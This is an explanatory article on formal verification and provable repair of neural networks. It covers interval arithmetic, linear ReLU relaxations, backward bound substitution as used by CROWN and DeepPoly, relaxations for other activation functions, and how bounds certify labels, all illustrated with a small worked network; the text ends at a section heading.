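# Linear bounds on neuron activations: certifying and repairing neural networks

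## What are verification, repair and bounds on neurons?

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a set, including untested ones. When such a proof fails, neural network repair changes the network's weights until the requirement holds. Much of the work in both fields relies on linear bounds, which are linear functions of the inputs that provably stay above or below a neuron's value. The best tools in the yearly verification contest propagate these bounds through the network and split hard problems into cases, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

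People verify that a neural network meets particular requirements, for instance that making a photograph of a cat slightly brighter should not change its label. They don't try to prove that the network is correct in general because, as Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, there is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat to compare the network with.

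### A classifier as arithmetic

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, z. A fixed nonlinear function turns z into the activation, h, which is passed to the next layer. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits the nonlinear function, and its sums are the class scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the label. Training chooses the weights and biases. After training they are constants, so the network is a fixed mathematical function and one can prove theorems about it.

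A network small enough to work through by hand makes these terms concrete, and it will serve again later. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1, so that the possible inputs fill a square. It has two hidden neurons and three classes, A, B and C:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- yA = 0, yB = h1 + h2 - 3.5 and yC = h2 - h1 - 2.5

For the input x1 = 0.5, x2 = -1, the pre-activations are z1 = -0.5 and z2 = 1.5. ReLU sets the first to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so h1 = 0 and h2 = 1.5. The scores are yA = 0, yB = -2 and yC = -1, so the label is A.

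Verifiers seldom reason about the label directly. They work with margins, where a margin is the score of the wanted class minus the score of one competing class. With A as the wanted class, the example has two:

- yA - yB = 3.5 - h1 - h2
- yA - yC = 2.5 + h1 - h2

At the input above, the margins are 2 and 1. The network gives the wanted label exactly when every margin is positive (a margin of zero is a tie), so we can check the label by checking the signs of the margins. A ten-class network needs nine margins. The two formulas also show that increasing h2 lowers both margins, while increasing h1 lowers A's margin over B and raises its margin over C.

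Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, divide a classifier into a feature extractor and a classifier head. The extractor is the earlier layers, which turn the input into a vector of features, and the head is the few remaining layers, which turn those features into scores. In the small network, the extractor computes (h1, h2) from (x1, x2), and the head consists of the three score formulas. The distinction matters for repair because one can change the weights in either part.

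### Properties, and why tests cannot prove them

Nearly all the requirements that verifiers handle have the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set." Albarghouthi calls the condition on the input the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition.

The standard example is robustness, usually tested on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. For an image of a 7 that the network labels correctly, the input set contains every image in which each of the 784 pixels differs from the original by at most 0.1. The output set contains every score vector in which the score for 7 is higher than the other nine. If the property holds, no change within that limit can alter the label, whether it comes from lighting, a dirty lens or an attacker. For the small network, the property of interest is that every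 point in the square gets label A.

An input set can also describe a situation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its prototype neural version consists of 45 small networks, each of which turns five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft into scores for five pieces of steering advice. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced these networks as a verification problem in *Reluplex*, a paper named after the verifier it presents. One of their ten properties concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself: in every such encounter, the score for "clear of conflict" has to stay below a fixed threshold. (In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so margins there change sign.)

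Trying inputs one by one can never finish checking a property, because the set of images around the 7 is infinite. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power 784 images, a number with 237 digits. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient because a network is a continuous function and can behave wrongly between the sampled points.

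Adversarial attacks find faults more effectively than random sampling, but they can also miss them. An attack starts from an image and follows the slope of the margin downhill, which may or may not lead to a negative margin. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack still found a fault, which left 206 planted faults. In each of these cases the property is false but a competent search finds no fault, so a failed search is weak evidence at best that a property holds.

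### Counterexample, sound, complete

A counterexample is an input in the input set whose output falls outside the output set. One is enough to refute a property, and anybody can easily check it by running the network on it. So when two tools in the competition disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, and they run its counterexample through a reference copy of the network. A proof that no counterexample exists is much harder for outsiders to check.

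That is why a verifier must first be sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property. It should also be complete, meaning that it can decide every property one way or the other given enough time, though many useful tools give this up. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares failures of soundness and completeness to the two kinds of error in a statistical test. An unsound verifier may pass a faulty network, and an incomplete one may reject a correct one.

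*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, expresses the same distinction through margins. A complete verifier determines whether the smallest margin over the input set is positive. An incomplete one typically computes a lower bound on that minimum. If the bound is positive, so is the minimum, and the proof is finished. If the bound is negative, either a counterexample exists or the bound is too loose, and the verifier cannot determine which.

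People settle for that because verification can take too much computing time. A ReLU neuron has two modes, passing its input on or outputting zero. Once the mode of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But n neurons allow up to 2^n combinations of modes, which is about 10^90 for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Their own verifier avoided most of the splitting into cases, but it still needed about four and a half days of computing in total to prove the property about the distant intruder on 41 of the networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

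Verification tools have improved considerably since then. In the 2026 competition, the ACAS Xu benchmark contained 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes each, and three tools decided all of them, finding that 139 properties held and 47 did not. Larger image classifiers remain harder, and even a complete verifier may not finish in the time allowed. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial in which the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about such networks and left 2,994 undecided.

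### A bound on a neuron

Incomplete verifiers get their estimates from linear bounds, as do the fast inner steps of many complete verifiers. A linear lower bound on a neuron is a function a·x + b of the inputs that is never above the neuron's true value on the stated input set, and a linear upper bound is one that is never below it.

In the small network, x1 + x2 is a linear lower bound on the activation h1 throughout the square, because max(0, z) is never less than z. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, the bound and h1 both equal 1, so the bound is exact. At x1 = 0.5, x2 = -1, the bound is -0.5 while h1 is 0, so the bound still holds but is loose. The constant 0 is also a lower bound on h1, and it is loose at the first input and exact at the second. Choosing between such candidates is a large part of the skill in using linear bounds. These bounds are useful because the minimum of a linear formula over a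 box is easy to find, while the minimum of the network itself is much harder to find.

### Point repair and region repair

When a verifier or a user finds a counterexample, the usual remedy is to add the bad input to the data and train the network further. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, list problems with this approach: the original training data may be private or lost, the new training may introduce new faults, and a network tuned on a few bad inputs tends to forget what it learned from the rest. Further training also doesn't guarantee that the fault is fixed.

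Provable repair requires that guarantee. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) formally defines the task as deciding, given an input set, an output set and a budget k, whether changing at most k of the network's parameters can make it map every input in the input set to an output in the output set. Verification also has to cover every input, so repair is a search that contains a verification problem. The paper conjectures that repair is also formally harder than verification.

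How hard repair is in practice depends first on the input set. In point repair, the set is a finite list of inputs, each with its desired output. In region repair, it contains every input in some continuous region, such as a box or a line segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate both with an MNIST classifier that correctly labels 96.5% of clean digits but only 20% of digits behind artificial fog. A point repair makes the network label some chosen foggy images correctly. A region repair can correct every image on the line from a clean image to its foggy version, where each point shows the same digit in a different thickness of fog. Region repair suits ACAS Xu because the requirements cover ranges of distance and speed. Running the repaired network on the list is enough to check a point repair, but checking a region repair requires a proof that covers every input in the region.

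A point repair can also affect other inputs. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that the small network should give label B at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. At that input h1 = h2 = 1, so yB is -1.5 and the network gives label A. Changing the constant in yB from -3.5 to -1.9 raises yB to 0.1, which completes the repair by altering a single number. It also changes the label to B at every input with x1 above 0.95, a strip along the whole right-hand edge of the square. If those inputs were also wrongly labelled A, the repair has generalised, meaning that it corrects similar faulty inputs that were not used to make it. If A was the right label for them, the repair has introduced new errors. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore say that, besides correcting the listed inputs, a repair should generalise, leave dissimilar inputs alone and not take too long to compute.

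Verification and repair both use bounds on neurons. With the original constants restored, bounds on h1 and h2 give bounds on the two margins, 3.5 - h1 - h2 and 2.5 + h1 - h2. If these bounds prove that both margins are positive over the whole square, every input in the square gets label A. If a network fails such a test, the same formulas show which neurons lower the margin, and a repair can change weights until the margin's lower bound is positive.

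## How does a verifier compute a linear lower bound on a neuron?

The simplest way to bound a neuron is with two numbers, its lowest and highest possible values. Verifiers still use this method for a first estimate, but its main weakness is that it often fails to prove properties that hold. Linear bounds remove much of this weakness.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic carries a range of possible values through the network, one operation at a time. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum is found by using the lower end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. For functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives a simpler rule, which is to apply the function to both ends of the range.

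In the small network both inputs lie between -1 and 1, so both pre-activations, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2, lie between -2 and 2. After ReLU, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. The margin of A over C, 2.5 + h1 - h2, is therefore at least 2.5 + 0 - 2 = 0.5, which proves that C never beats A. For the margin of A over B, 3.5 - h1 - h2, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 3.5 - 2 - 2 = -0.5, which doesn't rule out B beating A.

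In fact B never beats A either. h1 reaches 2 only at the corner x1 = x2 = 1, and h2 reaches 2 only at the corner x1 = 1, x2 = -1, so no input makes both equal 2. When both activations are positive, their sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2, and when only one is positive, the sum is just that activation, which is also at most 2. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 1.5, reached along the whole right-hand edge of the square.

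Intervals miss this because a range shows how large a neuron can get but not which inputs make it large. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, attribute the large overestimates of plain interval analysis to this loss of input dependence. It happens even before any ReLU is applied. The sum z1 + z2 equals 2·x1 because x2 cancels, so it lies between -2 and 2, but adding the two ranges gives -4 to 4. The excess can be larger in deeper networks. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Its true output range is -33 to about 18.9, but interval arithmetic gives -56 to 32.

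A verifier that stores the formulas x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 instead of two ranges gets the cancellation right without further effort.

### Two lines around a ReLU

A weighted sum of linear functions is linear, so the verifier can carry linear formulas through weighted sums exactly. ReLU is harder to handle because it is not linear. Suppose the verifier already knows that a neuron's pre-activation z always lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, then h = z, and if u is at most 0, then h = 0. Both formulas are linear, so these stable neurons need no approximation.

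That leaves the unstable neurons, for which l is negative and u is positive. For them the verifier uses a relaxation, which encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines:

k·z ≤ h ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l), where k is any number from 0 to 1

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the verifier DeepPoly, prove both sides in a few lines:

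- If z is negative, then h = 0. The lower line k·z is at most 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because z is at least l. Both inequalities hold.
- If z is zero or positive, then h = z. The lower line k·z is at most z because k is at most 1. For the upper line, multiply z ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l) by the positive number u - l. The term u·z appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves -l·z ≤ -l·u. Since -l is positive, this just means z ≤ u, which holds by assumption.

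The upper line joins the two end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Any other line that stays above ReLU at both ends also lies above this one in between, so the verifier has no choice to make. It does have to choose the slope k of the lower line, because no single line is exact for both negative and positive z. Setting k = 0 gives the constant 0, which is exact for negative z, and setting k = 1 gives z itself, which is exact for positive z.

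A verifier could keep both lower lines. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. But Singh and colleagues allow only one lower line per neuron, because with two, a sum of p unstable activations with positive weights would have 2^p different lower bounds, which is more than a million for p = 20.

For h1 and h2 in the small network, l = -2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.5·z + 1. This line is exact at both ends of the range, and its error is largest at z = 0, where it gives 1 but the activation is 0. In general, the largest error is -u·l/(u - l), also at z = 0, so a narrower range gives a tighter relaxation.

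### Backward substitution

To bound a margin, the verifier starts from its formula in terms of the last hidden layer and rewrites that formula until it contains only the inputs. Any hidden neuron can serve as the starting point in the same way. Each layer takes two steps:

1. Replace every activation by one of its two lines, using the lower line if its coefficient is positive and the upper line if its coefficient is negative.
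2. Replace every pre-activation by its weighted sum of the activations one layer earlier. This step is exact.

The rule in the first step keeps the bound sound. Multiplying h ≥ k·z by a positive coefficient preserves the inequality, while multiplying h ≤ the upper line by a negative coefficient reverses it. Each replacement therefore never raises the total, so the final formula is nowhere above the true margin. For an upper bound, the verifier swaps the two lines.

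For the margin of A over B, the calculation goes as follows:

- The margin is 3.5 - h1 - h2.
- Both coefficients are negative, so both activations get their upper line: 3.5 - (0.5·z1 + 1) - (0.5·z2 + 1) = 1.5 - 0.5·z1 - 0.5·z2.
- Inserting z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2 gives 1.5 - x1.

The verifier then concretises this bound, which means taking its lowest value over the input box. That value is 0.5, at x1 = 1, so B never beats A in the square. The bound is still loose, since the true minimum is 1.5. But x2 now cancels, as it should, which raises the bound from -0.5 to 0.5 and makes the proof possible.

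With two hidden layers, a neuron can reach the output by several paths, and only the total coefficient decides which line it gets. The example by Marzari and colleagues shows this. Its inputs lie between -2 and 2 and between -1 and 3. Call the first-layer activations p1 and p2 and the second-layer activations q1 and q2:

- p1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) and p2 = ReLU(-3·x1 + 4·x2)
- q1 = ReLU(4·p1 - 2·p2) and q2 = ReLU(2·p1 + p2)
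- output = -2·q1 + q2

Interval arithmetic puts the pre-activation of q1 between -36 and 28, so q1 is unstable. Its coefficient is -2, so the verifier replaces it with its upper line, which has slope 28/64 = 0.4375 and constant 15.75. The pre-activation of q2 is never negative, so q2 needs no relaxation. Substitution gives the bound -1.5·p1 + 2.75·p2 - 31.5, where both paths contribute to the coefficient of p2. The verifier then replaces p1, which has a negative coefficient, with its upper line of slope 7/12, and p2, which has a positive one, with a lower line, here with k = 0. The result is about -1.75·x1 - 0.875·x2 - 35.9. Its minimum is -42, compared with -56 from interval arithmetic and a true minimum of -33.

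The verifier also gets a tighter bound by starting from the margin than by bounding the two scores separately. Singh and colleagues show this on a network with the same first layer as the small network. Its second layer has pre-activations h1 + h2 and h1 - h2 and activations h3 and h4, and its two scores are h3 + h4 + 1 and h4. Bounded separately, the first score is at least 1 and the second is at most 2, which guarantees only that the margin is at least -1. Subtracting the formulas first cancels h4 and leaves a margin of h3 + 1, which is at least 1. Verifiers therefore treat the subtraction as one more linear layer at the end of the network. LeCates and Wu (2026) describe this for Luna, their C++ bounding tool, in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

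A verifier can also stop the substitution at an earlier layer and insert the numerical bounds it already has there, which is faster and usually less precise. Interval arithmetic is the extreme case, in which the verifier stops after every layer.

### The matrix recurrence and its cost

In a network with many neurons per layer, matrices do the bookkeeping. Write W(i) and b(i) for the weights and biases of layer i, so that z(i) = W(i)·h(i-1) + b(i), where h(0) is the input x. Suppose the verifier has shown that its target is at least g(i)·h(i) + d(i), where g(i) is a row of coefficients, one for each neuron in layer i, and d(i) is a number. One round of substitution then gives a bound of the same form one layer earlier:

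- g(i-1) = g(i)·D(i)·W(i)
- d(i-1) = d(i) + g(i)·(D(i)·b(i) + e(i))

The diagonal matrix D(i) holds the slope of the line chosen for each neuron, and the vector e(i) holds its constant:

| Neuron | Its coefficient in g(i) | Slope in D(i) | Constant in e(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | any | 1 | 0 |
| u ≤ 0 | any | 0 | 0 |
| unstable | positive or zero | k | 0 |
| unstable | negative | u/(u - l) | -u·l/(u - l) |

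Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this recurrence in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* and named the method CROWN. For the margin of A over B, g(1) is (-1, -1), both slopes are 0.5 and both constants are 1. The recurrence gives g(0) = (-1, 0) and d(0) = 1.5, so the bound is again 1.5 - x1.

The verifier can concretise the last formula without a search, by setting every input with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and every input with a negative coefficient to its highest. If each pixel of an image may change by at most ε, the minimum is the formula's value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Zhang and colleagues also cover other input sets. For example, if ε limits the straight-line distance from the original image instead, the verifier multiplies ε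 by the square root of the sum of their squares.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one backward pass takes close to the same time as the gradient computation used in training, which also works backwards through the network. The full calculation takes many such passes, because the verifier needs bounds on hidden neurons too. In a network with m layers of n neurons, moving one row of coefficients back through one layer takes about n² multiplications, so bounding all n neurons of a layer takes about n³ multiplications for each earlier layer. There are up to m earlier layers, and the verifier repeats this for all m layers, so the total grows as m²·n³.

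That is a lot for a wide network, but far less than the up to 2^(m·n) combinations of ReLU modes that a complete verifier may have to check. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

### Why bounds on earlier neurons come first

The upper line of the relaxation depends on l and u, so a verifier needs these numerical bounds on a neuron's pre-activation before it can replace the activation. It can get good bounds by substituting back from the neuron to the input and concretising, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. This requires bounds on the preceding layers, so the verifier works forward from the first layer, whose bounds follow directly from the input box, and runs backward passes at each layer.

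Good bounds on early neurons tighten the lines and sometimes make a relaxation unnecessary. Suppose the small network had another hidden neuron with the pre-activation 3.5 - h1 - h2. Interval arithmetic only bounds this value between -0.5 and 3.5, so the neuron looks unstable. Backward substitution shows the value is at least 0.5, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and later layers can use the exact formula.

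To save time, Luna first runs interval arithmetic through the whole network, then runs backward passes to tighten the bounds only on neurons that look unstable. LeCates and Wu don't tighten the bounds on the other neurons because a stable neuron has an exact linear formula, however loose its numerical bounds are. They also skip the first layer, where intervals are already exact. The last backward pass starts from the margin. A faster variant called CROWN-IBP omits the middle stage and uses the interval bounds in every relaxation, which gives looser results. The example with two hidden layers uses interval bounds in this way to get its bound of -42.

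Wrong values of l or u would invalidate the proof. If the verifier assumed that z1 never exceeds 1, although it can reach 2, the upper line would be (z + 2)/3. At z = 2 this gives about 1.33, which is below the true activation of 2. The verifier therefore can't just estimate l and u by running the network on sample inputs, because the sampled values usually don't reach the ends of the true range. Marzari and colleagues do use samples and get tighter bounds, but their guarantees hold only with a stated probability, such as 99%.

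### How the slope can decide a proof

The lower line played no part in the margin of A over B, where both activations have negative coefficients. In the margin of A over C, 2.5 + h1 - h2, h1 has a positive coefficient, so the verifier has to choose k. Substitution gives

2.5 + k·z1 - (0.5·z2 + 1) = 1.5 + (k - 0.5)·x1 + (k + 0.5)·x2

With k = 0, the bound is 1.5 - 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Its minimum is 0.5, at x1 = 1, x2 = -1, so the proof succeeds. The true minimum of the margin is also 0.5. With k = 1, the bound is 1.5 + 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2, which falls to -0.5 at x1 = x2 = -1, so the proof fails. The network is correct at that corner, where the true margin is 2.5. The bound is negative there because the line with k = 1 gives -2 for h1, which is actually 0.

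Every k from 0 to 0.5 gives the best possible bound, 0.5. For larger k the bound is 1.5 - 2k, which is zero or negative from k = 0.75 on and so proves nothing. Plain intervals also gave 0.5 for this margin, so a linear bound with a badly chosen slope can be looser than intervals alone.

Fast-Lin, a forerunner of CROWN, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u - l), which is 0.5 here. CROWN and DeepPoly instead choose a slope k of 0 or 1 to minimise the area between the two lines. That area is u(u - l)/2 for k = 0 and -l(u - l)/2 for k = 1, so they use k = 1 when the range of z reaches further above zero than below it. The two methods' published rules differ when the areas are equal, as they are in the small network, although LeCates and Wu treat the methods as equivalent. In that case, DeepPoly uses k = 0 and proves that C never beats A, but CROWN uses k = 1 and fails to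 prove it.

Ties like this are rare in trained networks, where the area rule clearly helps. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest change per pixel for which each method could still certify the label, averaged over 100 test images. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, this average was 0.0082 with Fast-Lin and 0.0100 with CROWN, an improvement of 21%. CROWN took roughly twice as much computing time. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the improvement was 26%.

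The area depends only on the neuron's own range, not on how the rest of the network uses its output, so the line with the smallest area may not give the best bound on the margin. Later verifiers adjust each k to improve the final bound, and split the problem into cases when that is not enough.

### From Neurify to auto_LiRPA

Researchers combined these ideas between 2017 and 2020. Ehlers had described the triangle around an unstable ReLU and passed it to a general solver for linear constraints, but he computed l and u with plain interval arithmetic, which made them very loose. ReluVal, an earlier verifier by Wang and colleagues, kept linear formulas through stable neurons. At an unstable neuron, it replaced the formula with a numeric range and lost the dependence on the input from there on.

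Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches in their 2018 verifier, Neurify. At an unstable neuron, it keeps the formula and multiplies it by u/(u - l) for both bounds, then adds a constant to the upper one. For h1 in the small network, this reduces the largest possible error of the upper bound from 2 to 1. In their experiments, this method cut the overestimation by about 60% on average compared with ReluVal's.

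CROWN appeared in the same year and let the two lines have different slopes, which is why k can be chosen. In January 2019, Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly, which derives nearly the same calculation from abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing computer programs by enclosing all the values their variables can take. DeepPoly also handles convolutional networks and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

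All of these tools were limited to networks of a few standard shapes. In 2020 Xu, Shi and Zhang removed that restriction in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Their software library, auto_LiRPA, works on any computational graph, meaning any network of elementary operations that feed into one another. Each type of operation has its own pair of linear bounds, and a single procedure passes the coefficients backwards from one operation to the next. If an operation's output feeds into several later ones, the procedure adds up the coefficients from all of them before passing the sum further back. This let Xu and colleagues bound DenseNet and ResNeXt, two image classifiers with branching connections, and Transformers, the architecture behind language models.

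auto_LiRPA now does the bounding inside α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. According to LeCates and Wu, these took the first two places in the two verification competitions before their paper.

### Other activation functions

Backward substitution works for any activation function that fits between two lines. Tanh, for example, is an S-shaped function that rises from -1 to 1, curving upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. If the whole range of z is positive, the line through the two end points of the curve is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. If the whole range is negative, any tangent is a lower bound and the line through the end points is an upper bound. If the range includes zero, CROWN draws the upper line from the left end point so that it just touches the curve on the positive side, and finds the point of contact by a numerical search. It draws the lower line from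 the right end point in the same way, so that it touches the curve on the negative side. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, bounding such functions took only about 20% longer than bounding ReLU.

A verifier also needs bounds on products, since Transformers multiply computed values with each other. If x is at least lx and y is at least ly, then (x - lx)(y - ly) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives the linear lower bound x·y ≥ ly·x + lx·y - lx·ly. The other three combinations of lower and upper limits on x and y give a second lower bound and two upper bounds in the same way.

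With such building blocks, a verifier can break an unfamiliar activation function into simpler operations and bound each one, but this has the same weakness as intervals. For example, the LiSHT function, z·tanh(z), is never negative. If z lies between -1 and 1, then tanh(z) lies between about -0.76 and 0.76. The product rule treats the two factors as independent, so it must allow for a negative z together with a positive tanh(z). Its lower bound at z = 0 is therefore -0.76 at best, although the function is 0 there. The alternative has been to work out a relaxation by hand for each new function.

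Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, found a simpler general method called SLiR. It fixes the slope of a line, then shifts the line up or down until it is sound. For an activation function f and a slope s, the upper line is s·z + c, where c is the largest value of f(z) - s·z between l and u. The lower line uses the smallest value. Every slope gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can change the slopes without a new proof. For LiSHT and slope 0, the shift puts the lower line at 0. For ReLU, the method gives both lines of the usual relaxation.

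The largest value of f(z) - s·z can only occur at l, at u or at a point where the slope of f equals s. Tanh has at most two such points, and a short formula gives them. For example, if z is between -2 and 2 and s = 0.5, the slope of tanh equals s at z = 0.88 and z = -0.88. Among these two points and the two ends, tanh(z) - 0.5·z is largest at 0.88, where it is about 0.27. So 0.5·z + 0.27 is an upper bound (with the constant rounded up), and by symmetry 0.5·z - 0.27 is a lower bound.

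Some functions have no such formula, including GELU, which many language models use. For these, SLiR needs only a limit on how steep the function can get. It uses this limit and a set of sampled values to build two chains of straight segments that enclose the curve. It builds the chains once, before the optimisation starts, and then shifts its lines against them instead of the curve.

Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times more properties than earlier methods. This matches their result for LiSHT on MNIST, where SLiR proved 86 of 100 robustness properties and the best competing method proved 11. α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that optimises its slopes, proved 9. An attack found counterexamples for five of the 100, so no sound verifier could have proved more than 95.

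The gains are much smaller for functions that already had good relaxations. On the same images, SLiR proved 75 properties for GELU, against 73 for the best competitor, and tied for Swish, a similar function. On separate MNIST networks, its best results were 21 against 20 for tanh and 33 against 33 for sigmoid, another S-shaped function. No method proved any properties on the CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT. SLiR was also slower than α-CROWN in most of the MNIST tests; with LiSHT, it took 6,940 seconds and α-CROWN took 3,625.

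SLiR therefore helps most with functions for which nobody has worked out a good relaxation by hand. It also makes new functions easier to add. The activation functions that both tools support take 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN and 154 in SLiR.

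## What does a bound prove about the label of an input?

Over the square, the small network's margin for A over B is at least 1.5 - x1, and its margin for A over C is at least 1.5 - 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Both of these linear lower bounds have a minimum of 0.5 over the square. Together they prove that the network gives label A to every input in the square. The proof uses a short theorem that nearly all certificates of this kind use.

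### The theorem

Let S be a set of inputs and c the wanted class. For every other class j, let m_j(x) be the margin of c over j at input x, and let L_j be a linear lower bound on m_j that holds throughout S. If the minimum of L_j over S is positive for every j, the network gives label c to every input in S.

To prove this, take any input x in S and any other class j. The margin m_j(x) is at least L_j(x), and L_j(x) is at least the minimum of L_j over S, which is positive. So c scores higher than j at x, and since this is true for every j, c has the highest score.

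The theorem assumes that L_j is a lower bound, which backward substitution ensures. *FocusBranch* (2026), which deals with attackers who may change only a few pixels, proves this in full by induction over the layers.

These bounds hold only on the region the verifier computed them for. In the small network, the bound 1.5 - x1 depends on z1 and z2 staying between -2 and 2. At x1 = 0, x2 = 4, which is outside the square, the formula still gives 1.5, but h1 is 4, so yB is 0.5 and the label is B.

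### A negative bound proves nothing

The converse of the theorem is false, because an input can get label A even where the lower bound on its margin is negative. Suppose we raise the constant in yB from -3.5 to -2.5. The margin of A over B becomes 2.5 - h1 - h2, and its lower bound becomes 0.5 - x1, which falls to -0.5 at the right-hand edge of the square. But h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, so the true margin is at least 0.5 and every input still gets label A.

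Raising the constant further, to -1.5, changes the bound to -0.5 - x1, which has a minimum of -1.5, and the network now gives label B along the right-hand edge. The bound's minimum is negative in both cases, but only the second network has counterexamples.

A verifier that finds a negative bound can run the network at the input where the bound is lowest, and that input is sometimes a counterexample. If it isn't, one may still exist elsewhere. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes, the verifier then usually splits the problem into parts with tighter bounds until it has proved each part or found a counterexample.

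### The network's label and the true label

The theorem is about the label the network gives, which may be wrong. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), the wanted class in a robustness test is whatever label the network gives to the original image. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the same convention, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) calls the property label preservation. If a network mistakes a particular 7 for a 1, a verifier may then correctly prove that all similar images also get label 1, even though that label is wrong for all of them.

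*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) instead starts from a sample whose correct class is known. Under this definition, the misread 7 fails because its margin is negative even with no pixels changed.

Someone still has to justify the assumption that every image in the set shows a 7. This assumption is safe for tiny pixel changes but false for large ones. If each pixel may change by up to 0.5, the set around every MNIST digit contains the same uniformly grey image, so no network could pass the test for both a 7 and a 1. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, which can matter when the margin is very small.

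### From a number to a region

For the network with -2.5 in yB, the bound on the margin of A over B is 0.5 - x1. Its minimum on the square is negative, so the theorem doesn't apply to the whole square. But the bound holds at each input separately, so the margin is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5. The bound on the margin of A over C is positive on the whole square. Together, the two bounds prove that every input in the square with x1 below 0.5 gets label A. These inputs make up three quarters of the square's area.

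Concretising the bound to -0.5 would lose this information. Interval arithmetic doesn't provide it either, because its lower bound here is the constant -1.5, which is not positive for any input.

Each condition L_j(x) > 0 selects one side of a flat boundary in the input space. The conditions for all competing classes, together with the sides of the box, enclose a polytope, which is a polygon in two dimensions. Every input in the polytope provably gets the wanted label, so the polytope lies inside the preimage of that label. Some repair methods use the same construction with the features of a hidden layer in place of the inputs.

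### Under- and over-approximations

An under-approximation is a region inside the preimage, and an over-approximation is a region that contains the whole preimage. A verifier gets an over-approximation from upper bounds on the margins.

In the network with -1.5 in yB, h1 is at least z1 and h2 is at least z2, so the margin of A over B is at most 1.5 - z1 - z2 = 1.5 - 2·x1. An input with label A has a positive margin, so its x1 must be below 0.75. The region x1 < 0.75 is thus an over-approximation of the preimage of A, and it also contains some inputs with label B, such as x1 = 0.7, x2 = 1. The region x1 < -0.5 is an under-approximation, because the lower bound on the margin, -0.5 - x1, is positive there. When -0.5 ≤ x1 < 0.75, these bounds don't determine the label.

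Only the under-approximation guarantees that the inputs inside it get the wanted label. An over-approximation guarantees that the inputs outside it don't get that label, which is useful when the output is dangerous. For example, if a region contains every state from which a robot will hit an obstacle, then all states outside the region are safe.

Under-approximations can also prove that a property holds for a certain share of the inputs. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) calls this a quantitative property. With -2.5 in yB, for example, the single bound 0.5 - x1 proves that at least 70% of the square gets label A, but it can't prove that the whole square does. An over-approximation can't prove such a claim, because part of its area may have other labels.

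### PREMAP

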